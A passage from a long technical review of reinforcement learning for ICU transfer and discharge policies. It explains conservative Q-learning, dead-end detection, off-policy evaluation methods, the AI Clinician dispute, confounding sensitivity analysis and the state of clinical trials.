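For a transfer model this small, however, the difficulty is mostly theoretical. Testing all 1,024 fixed policies in 21 hospital tables takes 21,504 small calculations, which a laptop can do quickly. The number of policies becomes very large only if the policy can also change over time. A separate rule for each of 14 six-hour steps gives about $10^{42}$ policies. Running the full hospital simulation for every combination of 11 thresholds and 21 tables would take about 19 days on one laptop, at two hours per run.

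*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) offers a compromise for larger problems. Its imaginary opponent can switch between models only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ keeps each model in place for longer but slows the calculation. The researchers tested the method on 250 artificial medical problems, each with 20 levels of health, three treatments, a week of daily decisions and 15 models. It achieved the lowest maximum regret of the methods that finished within ten minutes on average, and it still did well on 100 models not used to find the policy.

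*Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2020) is closer to the ICU problem because it combines several models with a limit on capacity. Each decision has two possible actions, like the choice between waiting and transfer, and the transition probabilities and rewards can differ between models. The method is designed for medical resources in general, not specifically for ICU beds.

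Keeping several models protects against errors that affect many scores together, such as differences between hospitals, but not against errors that all the models share. For example, estimating 21 tables from 21 hospitals would not remove confounding if doctors at every hospital based transfers on signs missing from the records.

### Why offline learning overrates rare actions

Offline reinforcement learning has a different weakness, because the maximum in the Q-learning formula can select an action whose value was overestimated from a few cases. Suppose survival is worth 100 and death 0. At score 10, clinicians transfer almost everyone, and the estimated value of transfer from the records is 70. Only three patients stayed on the ward, where the true chance of survival is 60%. There is a 22% chance that all three survived ($0.6^3 = 0.216$), in which case the algorithm estimates the value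 of waiting at 100 and recommends leaving the sickest patients on the ward.

The error then spreads to other scores. When the algorithm updates the value of waiting at score 9, it credits every patient who moves to score 10 with 100 instead of 70, so waiting at 9 also looks safer than it is. An algorithm that learned by trial and error would correct the estimate after patients died under its recommendation, but an offline algorithm learns only from existing data and can't test what it recommends. If it uses a neural network, it may even assign a high value to an action that no clinician took in a similar state.

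The problem is greater for drug doses because there are more actions. Sepsis studies often combine five levels of fluid with five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure, which makes 25 choices. If 24 were as rare and as poor as waiting was in the example, there would be an over 99% chance that at least one looked better than 70. A transfer decision has only two actions, so the algorithm has fewer chances to pick an action that looks good only by luck, but a wrong choice can still be fatal.

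Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that clinicians rarely took. In one version, the algorithm reduces a policy's estimated value at each state by

$$\alpha\Big(\frac{1}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\Big)$$

where $a$ is the action the policy takes in state $s$, $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the share of clinicians' decisions in that state that were $a$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the three patients who waited were among 100 at score 10, the share is 0.03. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is about 32 points, which brings waiting down from 100 to 68. Transfer loses almost nothing, so the algorithm now recommends it.

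This penalty depends on how rarely clinicians chose an action, not on how many examples the records contain. If 3,000 of 100,000 patients at score 7 went to the ICU early, the records contain enough examples to estimate the value of transfer precisely, but the penalty is again 32 points. If transfer is worth 90 points and waiting 70, the algorithm values transfer at only 58 and recommends waiting. It preserves clinicians' habits even where the data support a change. Lowering $\alpha$ would allow the change but weaken the protection at score 10.

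Early transfers are uncommon, so a conservative algorithm trained on the Kaiser hospitals' records would probably transfer fewer patients proactively. A robust policy for the Kaiser model transfers more, yet developers could call either policy "safe".

Most recent tests of these methods in intensive care have concerned treatment. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) discusses batch-constrained Q-learning, which excludes actions that the records do not support, a stricter approach than penalising them. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains every policy with the same conservative algorithm and varies only the reward, so any difference between the policies comes from the reward.

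The sedation study discussed earlier, *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, shows that staying close to clinicians' doses does not correct a poor reward. It penalized departures from those doses and, as a further safeguard, trained two networks to estimate each dose's value and used the lower estimate when updating them. The study's two policies were both close to clinicians' doses on average, but they had opposite associations with mortality.

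Conservative methods can't correct badly prepared data either, as the simulated insulin trial by Frost and colleagues showed. They also don't remove confounding. If doctors left the three patients at score 10 on the ward because they looked unusually well, a penalty for rarity may happen to give the right answer, but it doesn't estimate what would have happened to the other patients at that score had they stayed on the ward.

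### Avoiding dead ends

An algorithm can also learn which actions to avoid without trying to find the best one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), by Fatemi and colleagues, defines a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever clinicians do next. The aim is to identify treatments likely to lead to a dead end before the patient reaches one.

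The algorithm learns two values for each treatment. For one, it uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, and for the other, +1 for survival and 0 otherwise. It does not discount either. The first value estimates the risk of death if all later treatment is as good as possible, so a value near −1 means that even the best later care is unlikely to help. The central rule, the "security condition", limits how often a policy may choose a risky treatment:

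$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 - P_D(s,a)$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $P_D(s,a)$ is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end. If waiting at score 9 had a 30% chance of leading to a dead end, the policy could choose it at most 70% of the time. A hospital would more likely use a fixed limit, such as an alert whenever the risk of waiting exceeds 10%.

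This is less ambitious than computing the best policy, and it does not require assigning a value to a crash or a day in hospital. But it does not show which of the remaining actions is best, and it does not take beds into account. A rule that only minimised the risk of a dead end could therefore transfer everyone, as with the reward that only penalised crashes.

The records can also make a state look like a dead end when it is not. If nearly all patients in a state died because they had declined rescue treatment, the algorithm may wrongly classify that state as one nobody can survive. A hospital that acted on this could stop treating patients who would have survived. This is another reason to exclude patients with treatment limits. Hospitals should also treat a predicted dead end as a reason to act earlier rather than to give up.

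*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method by estimating the range of possible results of a treatment, so that developers can give more weight to bad ones. It uses records of 6,188 patients with sepsis, 836 of whom died, and the 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs described above. Like the original work, it concerns treatment rather than transfer decisions.

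### Adapting when conditions change

All of these methods learn from past data, so a new disease, a new ward or a change in staffing can make their policies out of date. An adaptive algorithm continues to learn while in use. The one in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Parker and colleagues, 2026) experiments more when it detects a change.

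Their algorithm adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried, the opposite of the conservative penalty. This makes sense when an algorithm can test its guesses, because a bad result soon lowers the estimate. In simplified form, the bonus is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p\,\sqrt{t}}$$

where $t$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried the action in that state and $p$ measures how well the latest change of state fits recent experience. The bonus normally shrinks as $t$ grows. If the environment changes, $p$ falls, the bonus rises and the algorithm starts to explore again. Once the recent data reflect the new conditions, $p$ recovers.

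Bui and colleagues tested this on the allocation of COVID-19 patients to 40 Texas hospitals over 1,274 days from 2020 to 2024. Each day, the algorithm received the number of patients in each hospital and the number of new arrivals, and divided the arrivals among the hospitals. Its reward fell by one point for every patient above a hospital's capacity. On day 637, the researchers changed how the simulator carried over each hospital's COVID-19 occupancy from one day to the next.

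Before the change, the algorithm performed about as well as a similar one that could not detect changes. Afterwards, its cumulative regret (the total reward lost over time compared with the best policy) was clearly lower. Bui and colleagues conclude that the method could save more people in the real world, but the test did not measure this, because the reward was based on overcrowding rather than deaths. The arrivals came from real data, but the change was artificial, and all COVID-19 patients counted the same regardless of severity.

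This test is closer to ICU transfer than the dosing studies are because it concerns limited hospital capacity. But it covers the choice between hospitals, not whether a particular ward patient needs intensive care. Exploration is much harder to justify for the intensive care decision because, after a sudden change, the algorithm would experiment most when clinicians knew least about the new conditions.

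A hospital could use the detector without the exploration. If patients' scores begin to change in ways that are unlikely under the model, staff could suspend its recommendations and investigate. They would have to look at many patients together, because unlikely changes also happen in normal times.

### Withholding a recommendation

A model can also withhold a recommendation when the evidence is too weak. Zhao argues that a measure of uncertainty should determine whether the system makes a recommendation, requests more information or refers the decision to a clinician. A system that abstains at the right times covers fewer decisions but may be more useful than one that always gives an answer.

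For a transfer, the modeller can estimate a plausible range for the gain, $Q(s,\text{transfer}) - Q(s,\text{wait})$. The model recommends transfer if the whole range is above zero, waiting if it is all below zero, and nothing otherwise. Take three invented groups of patients:

| Group | Estimated gain from transfer | Plausible range | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 to 8 | Transfer |
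| B | 1 | −2 to 4 | None |
| C | 8 | −4 to 20 | None |

The model abstains for both B and C, but the two groups need different responses. In group B, the wrong decision loses at most 4 points, so clinicians can reasonably decide based on how many beds are free. In group C, waiting could lose 20 points, so a doctor should see the patient soon. Showing the same blank screen for both groups would hide this difference.

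The ranges are useful only if they reflect how much a patient differs from those in the data, and many models cannot measure this. k-means clustering assigns every patient to the nearest cluster, even one who resembles nobody in the data. Similarly, the Kaiser model has a recommendation for every score from 1 to 10, although its data excluded patients admitted for planned surgery. Developers can set a maximum distance from known patients and list the groups for whom the model should not be used. They also need to check that the records contain enough similar patients who received each action.

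If the model gives no recommendation and nobody responds, the patient stays on the ward, just as if the model had recommended waiting. The hospital should therefore specify what happens when the model abstains, such as a bedside review within an hour or new blood tests. If the model abstains more often for a group with little data, such as patients with rare diseases, the hospital also needs enough staff to review these patients.

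Abstention does not protect against errors the model cannot detect. In the earlier confounding example, intensive care halved the risk of death but appeared to double it. With 100 times as many patients, the range around the wrong estimate would be narrow, and the model would recommend with high confidence that patients stay on the ward.

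## Testing a policy on past records

Before a hospital uses a transfer policy, someone has to estimate whether patients would do better under it than they do now. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from existing records of clinicians' own decisions. When a clinician's decision differed from the policy's recommendation, the records don't show how the patient would have fared under the policy.

All the methods in this section require records that contain everything that influenced both the clinicians' decisions and the patients' outcomes. They also require enough patients who received the actions the policy recommends. If the records don't meet these requirements, the methods still produce an estimate, often a plausible one.

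### Reweighting past stays

Importance sampling gives more weight to the stays that the new policy would make more common. If $G_n$ is the total reward in stay $n$, the estimated value of policy $\pi$ over $N$ stays is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, G_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

As before, $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the share of clinicians' decisions in state $s$ in which they chose action $a$. The weight is the product of one ratio for each decision in the stay.

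Suppose 100 patients have the same score and the policy would transfer all of them. Clinicians transferred only 20, of whom 16 survived. Each transferred patient has a weight of 1/0.20 = 5, and the 80 who stayed on the ward have a weight of 0. If the reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, the policy's estimated value is (16 × 5 × 100) / 100 = 80.

Nobody records the probability that a clinician would transfer a given patient, so researchers must estimate it. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, warns that the result depends critically on how good this estimate is. If they estimate the probability at 25% in this example, the weight falls to 4 and the estimated value to 64. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which would give 80 here with either probability. In general, this method introduces some bias but makes the estimated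 value much less erratic.

### How long stays use up the data

Most transfer policies recommend exactly one action in each state, so a stay gets a weight of 0 if the clinicians chose a different action even once.

A three-day ward stay with a decision every six hours has 12 decisions. If clinicians make the same choice as the policy 90% of the time, independently at each decision, the share of stays that match throughout is $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%. With 60% agreement, it is $0.6^{12}$, or about 0.2%. Out of 1,000 stays, about two would be left, each with a weight of 459, so one death more or less would decide the result.

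In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured the loss for a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, learned from MIMIC-III records. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the recommended treatment throughout. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because clinicians have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay. Even a policy of always choosing the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

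The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is $199^2/10{,}099$, or about 4. Gottesman and colleagues instead counted the patients with a weight above 0. The formula gives the same figure as that count if those weights are all equal, and a lower one otherwise.

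The problem also affects transfer policies, even though clinicians and the policy both leave most patients on the ward at most reviews. High agreement about waiting is little evidence of the benefit of the extra transfers, and it can even make a dangerous policy look good. In the Kaiser records, a policy of never transferring anyone matches the stays of patients who never went to the ICU. Of these patients, 2.2% died, compared with about 2.7% of all patients. Correct weights would count the very sick patients who stayed on the ward more heavily, but there may be almost none at the highest scores.

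Developers can keep more of the data by evaluating a policy that allows several reasonable actions in a state. Gottesman and colleagues point out that this also leaves clinicians room to use their judgement.

### Fitted values and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q evaluation makes use of stays that match the policy only in part. It resembles Q-learning, but the algorithm assumes that the policy under test makes the next decision, so the target for $Q(s,a)$ is

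$$r + \lambda\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The algorithm fits $Q$ to all the recorded steps, recalculates the targets and repeats until the values settle. The policy's estimated value is the average of $Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over patients' first states. The algorithm can combine the first day of one patient's stay with the second day of another's, so no single patient's treatment has to match the policy throughout. However, the estimate relies heavily on the fitted model. As in Q-learning, an error about a rarely used action spreads to the states that come before it.

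A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision,

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\hat Q(s_n, \pi(s_n)) + w_n\big(G_n - \hat Q(s_n, a_n)\big)\Big]$$

The term in round brackets is the model's error for a patient who received action $a_n$. In the example with 100 patients, the true value of transferring everyone is 80:

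| Assumed share transferred | Model's prediction | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (right) | 90 (wrong) | 80 | 80 |
| 25% (wrong) | 80 (right) | 64 | 80 |
| 25% (wrong) | 90 (wrong) | 64 | 82 |

The doubly robust estimate is right if either the weights or the model is right. But if doctors chose the 20 patients because of something missing from the records, both would be wrong, and the estimate could be wrong too.

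Different estimators can also rank policies differently. In the sepsis study, a policy's value could lie only between −100 and 100, and the clinicians' value was about 30. Unweighted importance sampling gave estimates many orders of magnitude outside this range. A model-based estimate put the learned policy at about 70, which would require no deaths and stays about half as long. A weighted doubly robust estimate also favoured the learned policy over the clinicians, although the model's overestimate partly carried over into it. With a weighted estimate that used no model, the advantage disappeared, and never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy.

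### Simulating patients with the g-formula

The g-formula estimates what would happen if everyone followed a stated rule. For a single decision it is

$$P_g(\text{death}) = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\; P(\text{death} \mid \ell,\, g(\ell))$$

where $\ell$ is a patient's recorded condition and $g(\ell)$ is the action the rule requires. The earlier example of confounding had 200 pale, confused patients, whose risk of death was 20% on the ward and 10% in the ICU, and 800 others, with risks of 2% and 1%. If the records show who looked pale and confused, the formula gives a mortality of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% if everyone goes to the ICU and 5.6% if everyone stays. The raw comparison had suggested that the ICU doubles the risk.

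For a sequence of decisions, researchers fit models of how patients' measurements change and how likely they are to die, then simulate stays:

1. Draw a patient's starting condition from the records.
2. Apply the rule.
3. Draw whether the patient survives the next period and, if so, the new measurements.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the patient dies or the follow-up ends.

The mortality under the rule is the share of simulated patients who die. Another 12 hours in the ICU may raise a patient's blood pressure, which then influences the next discharge decision. Ordinary adjustment would hold blood pressure constant and so remove part of the benefit of the extra care from the estimate. The simulation avoids this problem.

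### Discharge rules tested on 82,480 admissions

Simha and colleagues used the g-formula to evaluate ICU discharge rules on 82,480 admissions from MIMIC-IV. Their models included age, sex, where the patient came from and 18 measurements that change over time, such as heart rate, lactate and ventilator mode. Because detailed monitoring stops at discharge, they fitted one model for deaths in the ICU and another for deaths afterwards. The second model used measurements up to discharge and the time since discharge.

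They tested three rules:

- **Fixed.** Every patient leaves on day 3, whatever their condition. The researchers included this as a benchmark and do not regard it as safe.
- **Cautious.** A patient leaves only after meeting all 15 criteria on a checklist adapted from one published in 2003 for nurse-led discharge. They include a heart rate of no more than 100, almost no pain, and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, within a set range. A harmlessly low creatinine therefore also prevents discharge.
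- **Red-flag.** A patient leaves unless there is a sign of severe instability, such as an oxygen saturation below 85% or a mean blood pressure below 50 mmHg. As printed, the rule could discharge someone with a breathing tube, because controlled ventilation is a red flag but assisted ventilation is not.

| Rule | Estimated 90-day mortality (95% interval) | Deaths in the ICU | Median ICU stay | Mean ICU stay |
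|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice, simulated | 19.1% (18.4–21.5) | 6.2% | 2 days | 3.4 days |
| Fixed | 17.4% (16.7–20.1) | 5.2% | 3 days | 3 days |
| Red-flag | 18.0% (15.8–18.9) | 3.6% | 0.5 days | 1.8 days |
| Cautious | 86.0% (83.4–89.4) | 85.5% | 35 days | 40.6 days |

The simulation of current practice came close to the observed mortality of 20.08%. As with the Kaiser model, a match in total deaths is a weak test. Despite the close total, the simulation underestimated deaths in the ICU, with 6.2% of simulated patients dying there compared with 7.38% of real ones.

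The simulation also has to be accurate for care that patients did not receive. To check this, Simha and colleagues identified the patients at each review whose care so far was consistent with a rule. They then counted those for whom clinicians next did what the rule required (the match count) and calculated the percentage of the group they made up (the coverage rate). For both the cautious and the red-flag rule, the match count was above 10,000 and the coverage rate was about 60%, which seems adequate.

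Nearly all the matches were patients whom clinicians kept in the ICU, as the rule required. No patient left the ICU when the cautious rule required it, because clinicians discharge patients long before they meet all 15 criteria. The red-flag rule had 3,476 matching discharges in the first 12 hours and fewer than ten at later reviews.

Even the 3,476 discharges are few for testing this rule. Its median stay is half a day, so it would discharge at least half of all patients, more than 41,000 people, at the first review. Clinicians discharged at most about one in twelve of these patients at that point, presumably the healthiest. For the rest, the estimate depends on the models also holding for sicker patients.

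The figure of 86.0% comes from similar guesswork. By a rough calculation from the reported results, about 1% of simulated ICU patients die in each half-day under both current practice and the cautious rule. At that rate, someone who stays for all 180 half-days of the follow-up has an 84% chance of dying. But the cautious rule keeps many recovering patients in the ICU, and their risk should fall over time. The records contain little data for correcting the model, since only 0.8% of real stays lasted more than 30 days.

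Neither estimate is safe to act on. They do not show that careful discharge under the cautious rule raises mortality, or that most patients could leave after half a day under the red-flag rule. The red-flag rule's reported reduction in mortality of 1.2 percentage points is statistically significant, but it is barely larger than the gap of about one point between simulated and observed mortality. Another reason for doubt is that the fixed rule has the lowest estimated mortality in the table even though it ignores patients' condition.

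Simha and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They say their estimates for deaths after discharge are somewhat too similar across rules, and their estimates for deaths in the ICU are too extreme for long stays. Their data lacked diagnoses and medications. Simulated patients could not return to the ICU, although 18.9% of real discharged patients were readmitted within 90 days, most of them within a day. They also assume that the quality of care after discharge does not depend on anything unrecorded. They want more thorough clinical investigation before the results influence care.

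### How Lejarza and colleagues tested their discharge policy

Lejarza and colleagues randomly divided their MIMIC-III data into training and test sets 50 times, learning a new set of states and a new policy each time. For each test patient, they followed the recorded stay until the policy and the clinicians disagreed, then simulated the rest of the stay 100 times using transition probabilities estimated from the test set. This is better than reusing the training probabilities, because a policy may exploit chance errors in them.

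Each policy's total cost combined time in the ICU with a penalty for each unsuccessful discharge, meaning a readmission or death within 30 days. Resampling the test patients 2,000 times gave an uncertainty range for each cost. The upper limit for the policy's cost was consistently below the lower limit for the clinicians' cost.

The policy's effects depended on the penalty for an unsuccessful discharge. When the total penalty was about 40 times the cost of a 12-hour period in the ICU, the policy shortened the average stay by 0.88 days and reduced unsuccessful discharges by 2.00 percentage points. When the penalty was about 60 times that cost, unsuccessful discharges fell by 2.83 points, but the average stay became 2.4 days longer.

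A policy that keeps more patients in the ICU will have fewer unsuccessful discharges simply because it discharges fewer people. Lejarza and colleagues therefore compared their computed policy with a baseline that discharged the same number of patients, chosen at random. The random baseline had about the same rate of unsuccessful discharges as the clinicians, while the computed policy had a lower rate, so it was identifying patients at higher risk.

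However, the test stays excluded everyone who died in hospital, including the patients described earlier whom the policy would have discharged during a brief improvement. The reported gains therefore do not count such mistakes. Also, if the researchers judged an early discharge by the outcome recorded after the actual, later one, the patient's discharge may have succeeded because of the additional intensive care.

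In their check with 350 and 450 states, Lejarza and colleagues compared total costs, but two policies with the same total cost can still recommend different actions for the same patient. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their clustering from different random starting points, with 100 states each time, the resulting sepsis policies recommended the same treatment as the original policy only 26% of the time. Lejarza and colleagues call their policy a proof of concept and ask for tests in several hospitals, followed by clinical trials.

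### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute about off-policy evaluation concerns the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy published by Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It divides patients into about 750 learned states and recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Its developers estimated, using weighted importance sampling, that it would do better than clinicians, including on data from other hospitals.

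In an online critique the following year, Russell Jeter and colleagues reported that the same kind of evaluation usually rated a policy of giving no drugs above the clinicians' treatment. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They explained that when the method evaluates the zero-drug policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy does not get this advantage, because on average it recommends higher doses of blood-pressure drugs than clinicians gave.

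The reply shows that the AI Clinician is not effectively a zero-drug policy, but it doesn't solve the main problem, which is that every policy has its own set of matching patients, who may be unusual in less obvious ways. The method can rate withholding all treatment above ordinary care, so its ratings of other policies need independent support before anyone trusts them.

Komorowski and colleagues also defended the policy by noting that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. That rate helps when estimating the effect of one decision, but it is far too low for finding whole stays that match the policy. Even if clinicians had given the recommended treatment half the time, only about one in 8,000 stays of 13 steps would match at every step.

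As further evidence, they reported that their model predicted 22.47% mortality under clinicians' care, close to the actual 22.5%. Such a match is almost automatic, as explained for the Kaiser model.

The critique by Jeter and colleagues had weaknesses too. They built their own model from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and blood-pressure drugs, instead of reproducing the original system. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and said the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready to recommend doses for patients.

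Later work has made the limits of such models clearer. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a public problem for testing algorithms, based closely on the AI Clinician's design. They raised the minimum number of examples for including a treatment in a state from 5 to 20. In their model, 78% of patients survive whether treatments follow the clinicians' policy or are chosen at random, and 88% survive under the best policy.

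Chance alone can produce a gain of that size. Suppose five treatments all have a true survival rate of 78%, and the records contain 21 patients for each. The highest of the five recorded survival rates will be 88% on average. The sepsis model is more complicated, so this example does not prove that the whole gain is luck. Choudhary and colleagues did not test the best policy on separate data because they wanted a benchmark for algorithms. They warn against drawing medical conclusions from the benchmark.

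Some researchers have stopped relying on these estimates. For example, the 2021 sepsis study *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* omits statistical off-policy evaluation because a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients could score very highly.

*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) supplements the records with judgements about what would have happened to patients if they had received other treatments. In a sepsis simulator with 1,000 stays per dataset, perfect judgements raised the effective sample size to 994. Clinicians' judgements would be less accurate, especially for actions they rarely take.

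Simple shortcuts do not avoid the problem. Researchers sometimes plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommends, and judge the policy to be good if mortality is lowest where the difference is zero. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shaped curve for a random policy and for one that never treats anyone. The curve appeared because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were so small that they hardly affected the plot. The sedation study discussed earlier used a related measure, the correlation between deaths and agreement with the policy.

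### How much hidden confounding would change the answer?

No test can show that the records contain every confounder. Researchers can use bed supply as an independent check where it provides a suitable instrumental variable, but Simha and colleagues had no such variable for their discharge study. Researchers can instead calculate how much the result could change if an important confounder were missing.

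The most cautious bounds assume nothing about the missing outcomes. In the invented hospital from the earlier example, 16 of the 250 transferred patients died, as did 24 of the 750 who stayed on the ward. If doctors had transferred everyone, the other 750 might all have lived or all have died, so mortality could be anywhere from 1.6% to 76.6%. If everyone had stayed on the ward, it could be anywhere from 2.4% to 27.4%. These bounds are certain to contain the true mortality rates, but they can never show whether transfer helps.

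Researchers can narrow the bounds by limiting how strongly a hidden factor influences the decision. Let $e(x)$ be the probability of transfer given the recorded information $x$, and $e(x,u)$ the probability given also the hidden factor $u$. A sensitivity model assumes that the odds differ by no more than a factor $\Gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

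With $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding. For larger values, the computer varies each patient's importance weight within the limits this allows and finds the highest and lowest possible mortality. For the invented hospital, the results are:

| $\Gamma$ | Mortality if all transfer | Mortality if all wait | Benefit of transfer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 3.2% | −3.2 |
| 1.5 | 3.6% to 11.1% | 2.6% to 3.9% | −8.5 to +0.3 |
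| 2 | 2.4% to 16.1% | 2.3% to 4.5% | −13.8 to +2.1 |
| 9 | 0.3% to 58.9% | 0.8% to 11.3% | −58.1 to +11.0 |

If we assume no hidden confounding, transfer appears harmful. A hidden confounder that changed the odds of transfer by a factor of 1.5 would cast doubt on that conclusion. The actual factor in this example is 9, because doctors transferred 75% of the pale, confused patients (odds of 3) and 25% of all patients (odds of 1/3). The true benefit of 2.8 points lies within the last range.

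Researchers cannot learn $\Gamma$ from the data, but they can find a reasonable scale for it by leaving out a recorded factor, such as blood pressure, and seeing how much the estimated odds of transfer change. If important recorded factors change the odds by a factor of 2, a conclusion that fails at $\Gamma = 1.5$ is fragile. Long stays make conclusions more fragile because the errors multiply across decisions. A factor of 1.5 at each of 12 decisions can change the weight of a whole stay by a factor of up to 130.

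A quicker calculation is the E-value, which indicates how strongly a hidden factor would have to be associated with both the decision and the outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

The red-flag discharge rule had an estimated mortality of 18.0%, against 19.1% for current practice, a ratio of 1.06. The E-value is about 1.3, which suggests that an unrecorded factor associated with a 30% higher chance of one decision and a 30% higher risk of death could account for the whole benefit. A diagnosis missing from the data could easily be such a factor. The E-value is only a rough guide here because its formula is for a single decision.

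### A checklist before anyone uses the policy

Developers of a transfer policy can run these checks in order. A serious failure at an early step makes the later results hard to interpret.

1. Count how many patients received each recommended action, separately for waiting and transfer, at each score and stage of the stay. If hardly anyone at a given score went to the ICU early, the policy should leave that decision to clinicians.

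2. Calculate the effective sample size, and compare the patients who carry most of the weight with everyone else. If they are much healthier or had much shorter stays, the estimate describes a different population.

3. Evaluate simple policies in the same way, such as transferring nobody, transferring everybody, and transferring the same number of patients as the new policy but at random. If a plainly dangerous policy scores well, the evaluation is faulty.

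4. Use several estimators with different weaknesses, such as weighted importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and the g-formula, and repeat them with other reasonable rewards, as Roggeveen and colleagues did for ventilators. Agreement between estimators does not rule out hidden confounding, so report how large $\Gamma$ would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

5. Repeat the evaluation at a second hospital, without retraining the policy. Preparing the data can be a large part of the work. For the AI Clinician's second dataset, Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 free-text labels for prescriptions of a single drug, and excluded any hospital whose data they doubted. A policy can also succeed at both hospitals because their doctors rely on the same unrecorded signs.

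6. Ask clinicians to review cases in which the policy and the original doctors disagreed. To find cases worth reviewing, Roggeveen and colleagues subtract the model's value for the doctor's action from its value for the policy's action. Since a large difference may be the model's own mistake, reviewers should also see some randomly chosen disagreements. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts scored the possible treatments on a grid, and the highest score defined the best decision. Reviewers could rate waiting and transfer in the same way, without knowing which one the policy recommended or whether the patient survived.

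## Trials, monitoring and regulation in hospitals

A transfer policy that passes every check on past records is only a candidate for testing on patients. No published trial appears to have tested a transfer policy computed by reinforcement learning. The best evidence from use in hospitals is about risk scores that alert clinicians and leave the decision to them.

### How far reinforcement learning has come

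Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, searched the literature up to March 2022 and rated 36 papers by how close their algorithms were to clinical use. Thirty described models or prototypes, and the other six had reached validation, but only on past data. Every paper reported that the algorithm outperformed clinicians. The reviewers found a high risk of bias throughout, mainly because of how the researchers evaluated their policies. The same kind of evaluation can also favour a policy of never treating anyone, so such uniform success is a reason for caution.

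Later reviews report little progress in prospective testing. Biesheuvel, Dongelmans and Elbers knew of no published study that had tested reinforcement learning prospectively in an ICU when they wrote *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* (2024). *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) notes that the AI Clinician's results have still not been tested in a prospective trial.

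Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials up to November 2025, with about 100,000 patients. Half tested artificial intelligence and half other decision-support software. Eight improved part of the care process, such as how early staff recognised deterioration, but only two reported lower mortality. Their summary doesn't mention reinforcement learning or a transfer policy.

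The IntelliLung ventilator project is closer to testing reinforcement learning at the bedside. Its observational study was recruiting 530 patients at five sites in April 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit*. The study will mainly measure how well the settings that staff choose match the system's recommendations (TrialX), which cannot show whether patients would do better if staff followed the recommendations. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an offline reinforcement learning method for the project, but the system in the study may use a different one.

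### The Advance Alert Monitor in 19 hospitals

Kaiser has gone much further with the Advance Alert Monitor, whose score serves as the patient's state in the Kaiser transfer model. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied its introduction at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019.

The system recalculated each patient's score every hour. When a score reached the 8% alert level, a remote nurse reviewed the patient's chart and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and called the physician, who could start a rescue plan, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The rescue plan could include a proactive ICU transfer. The rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients.

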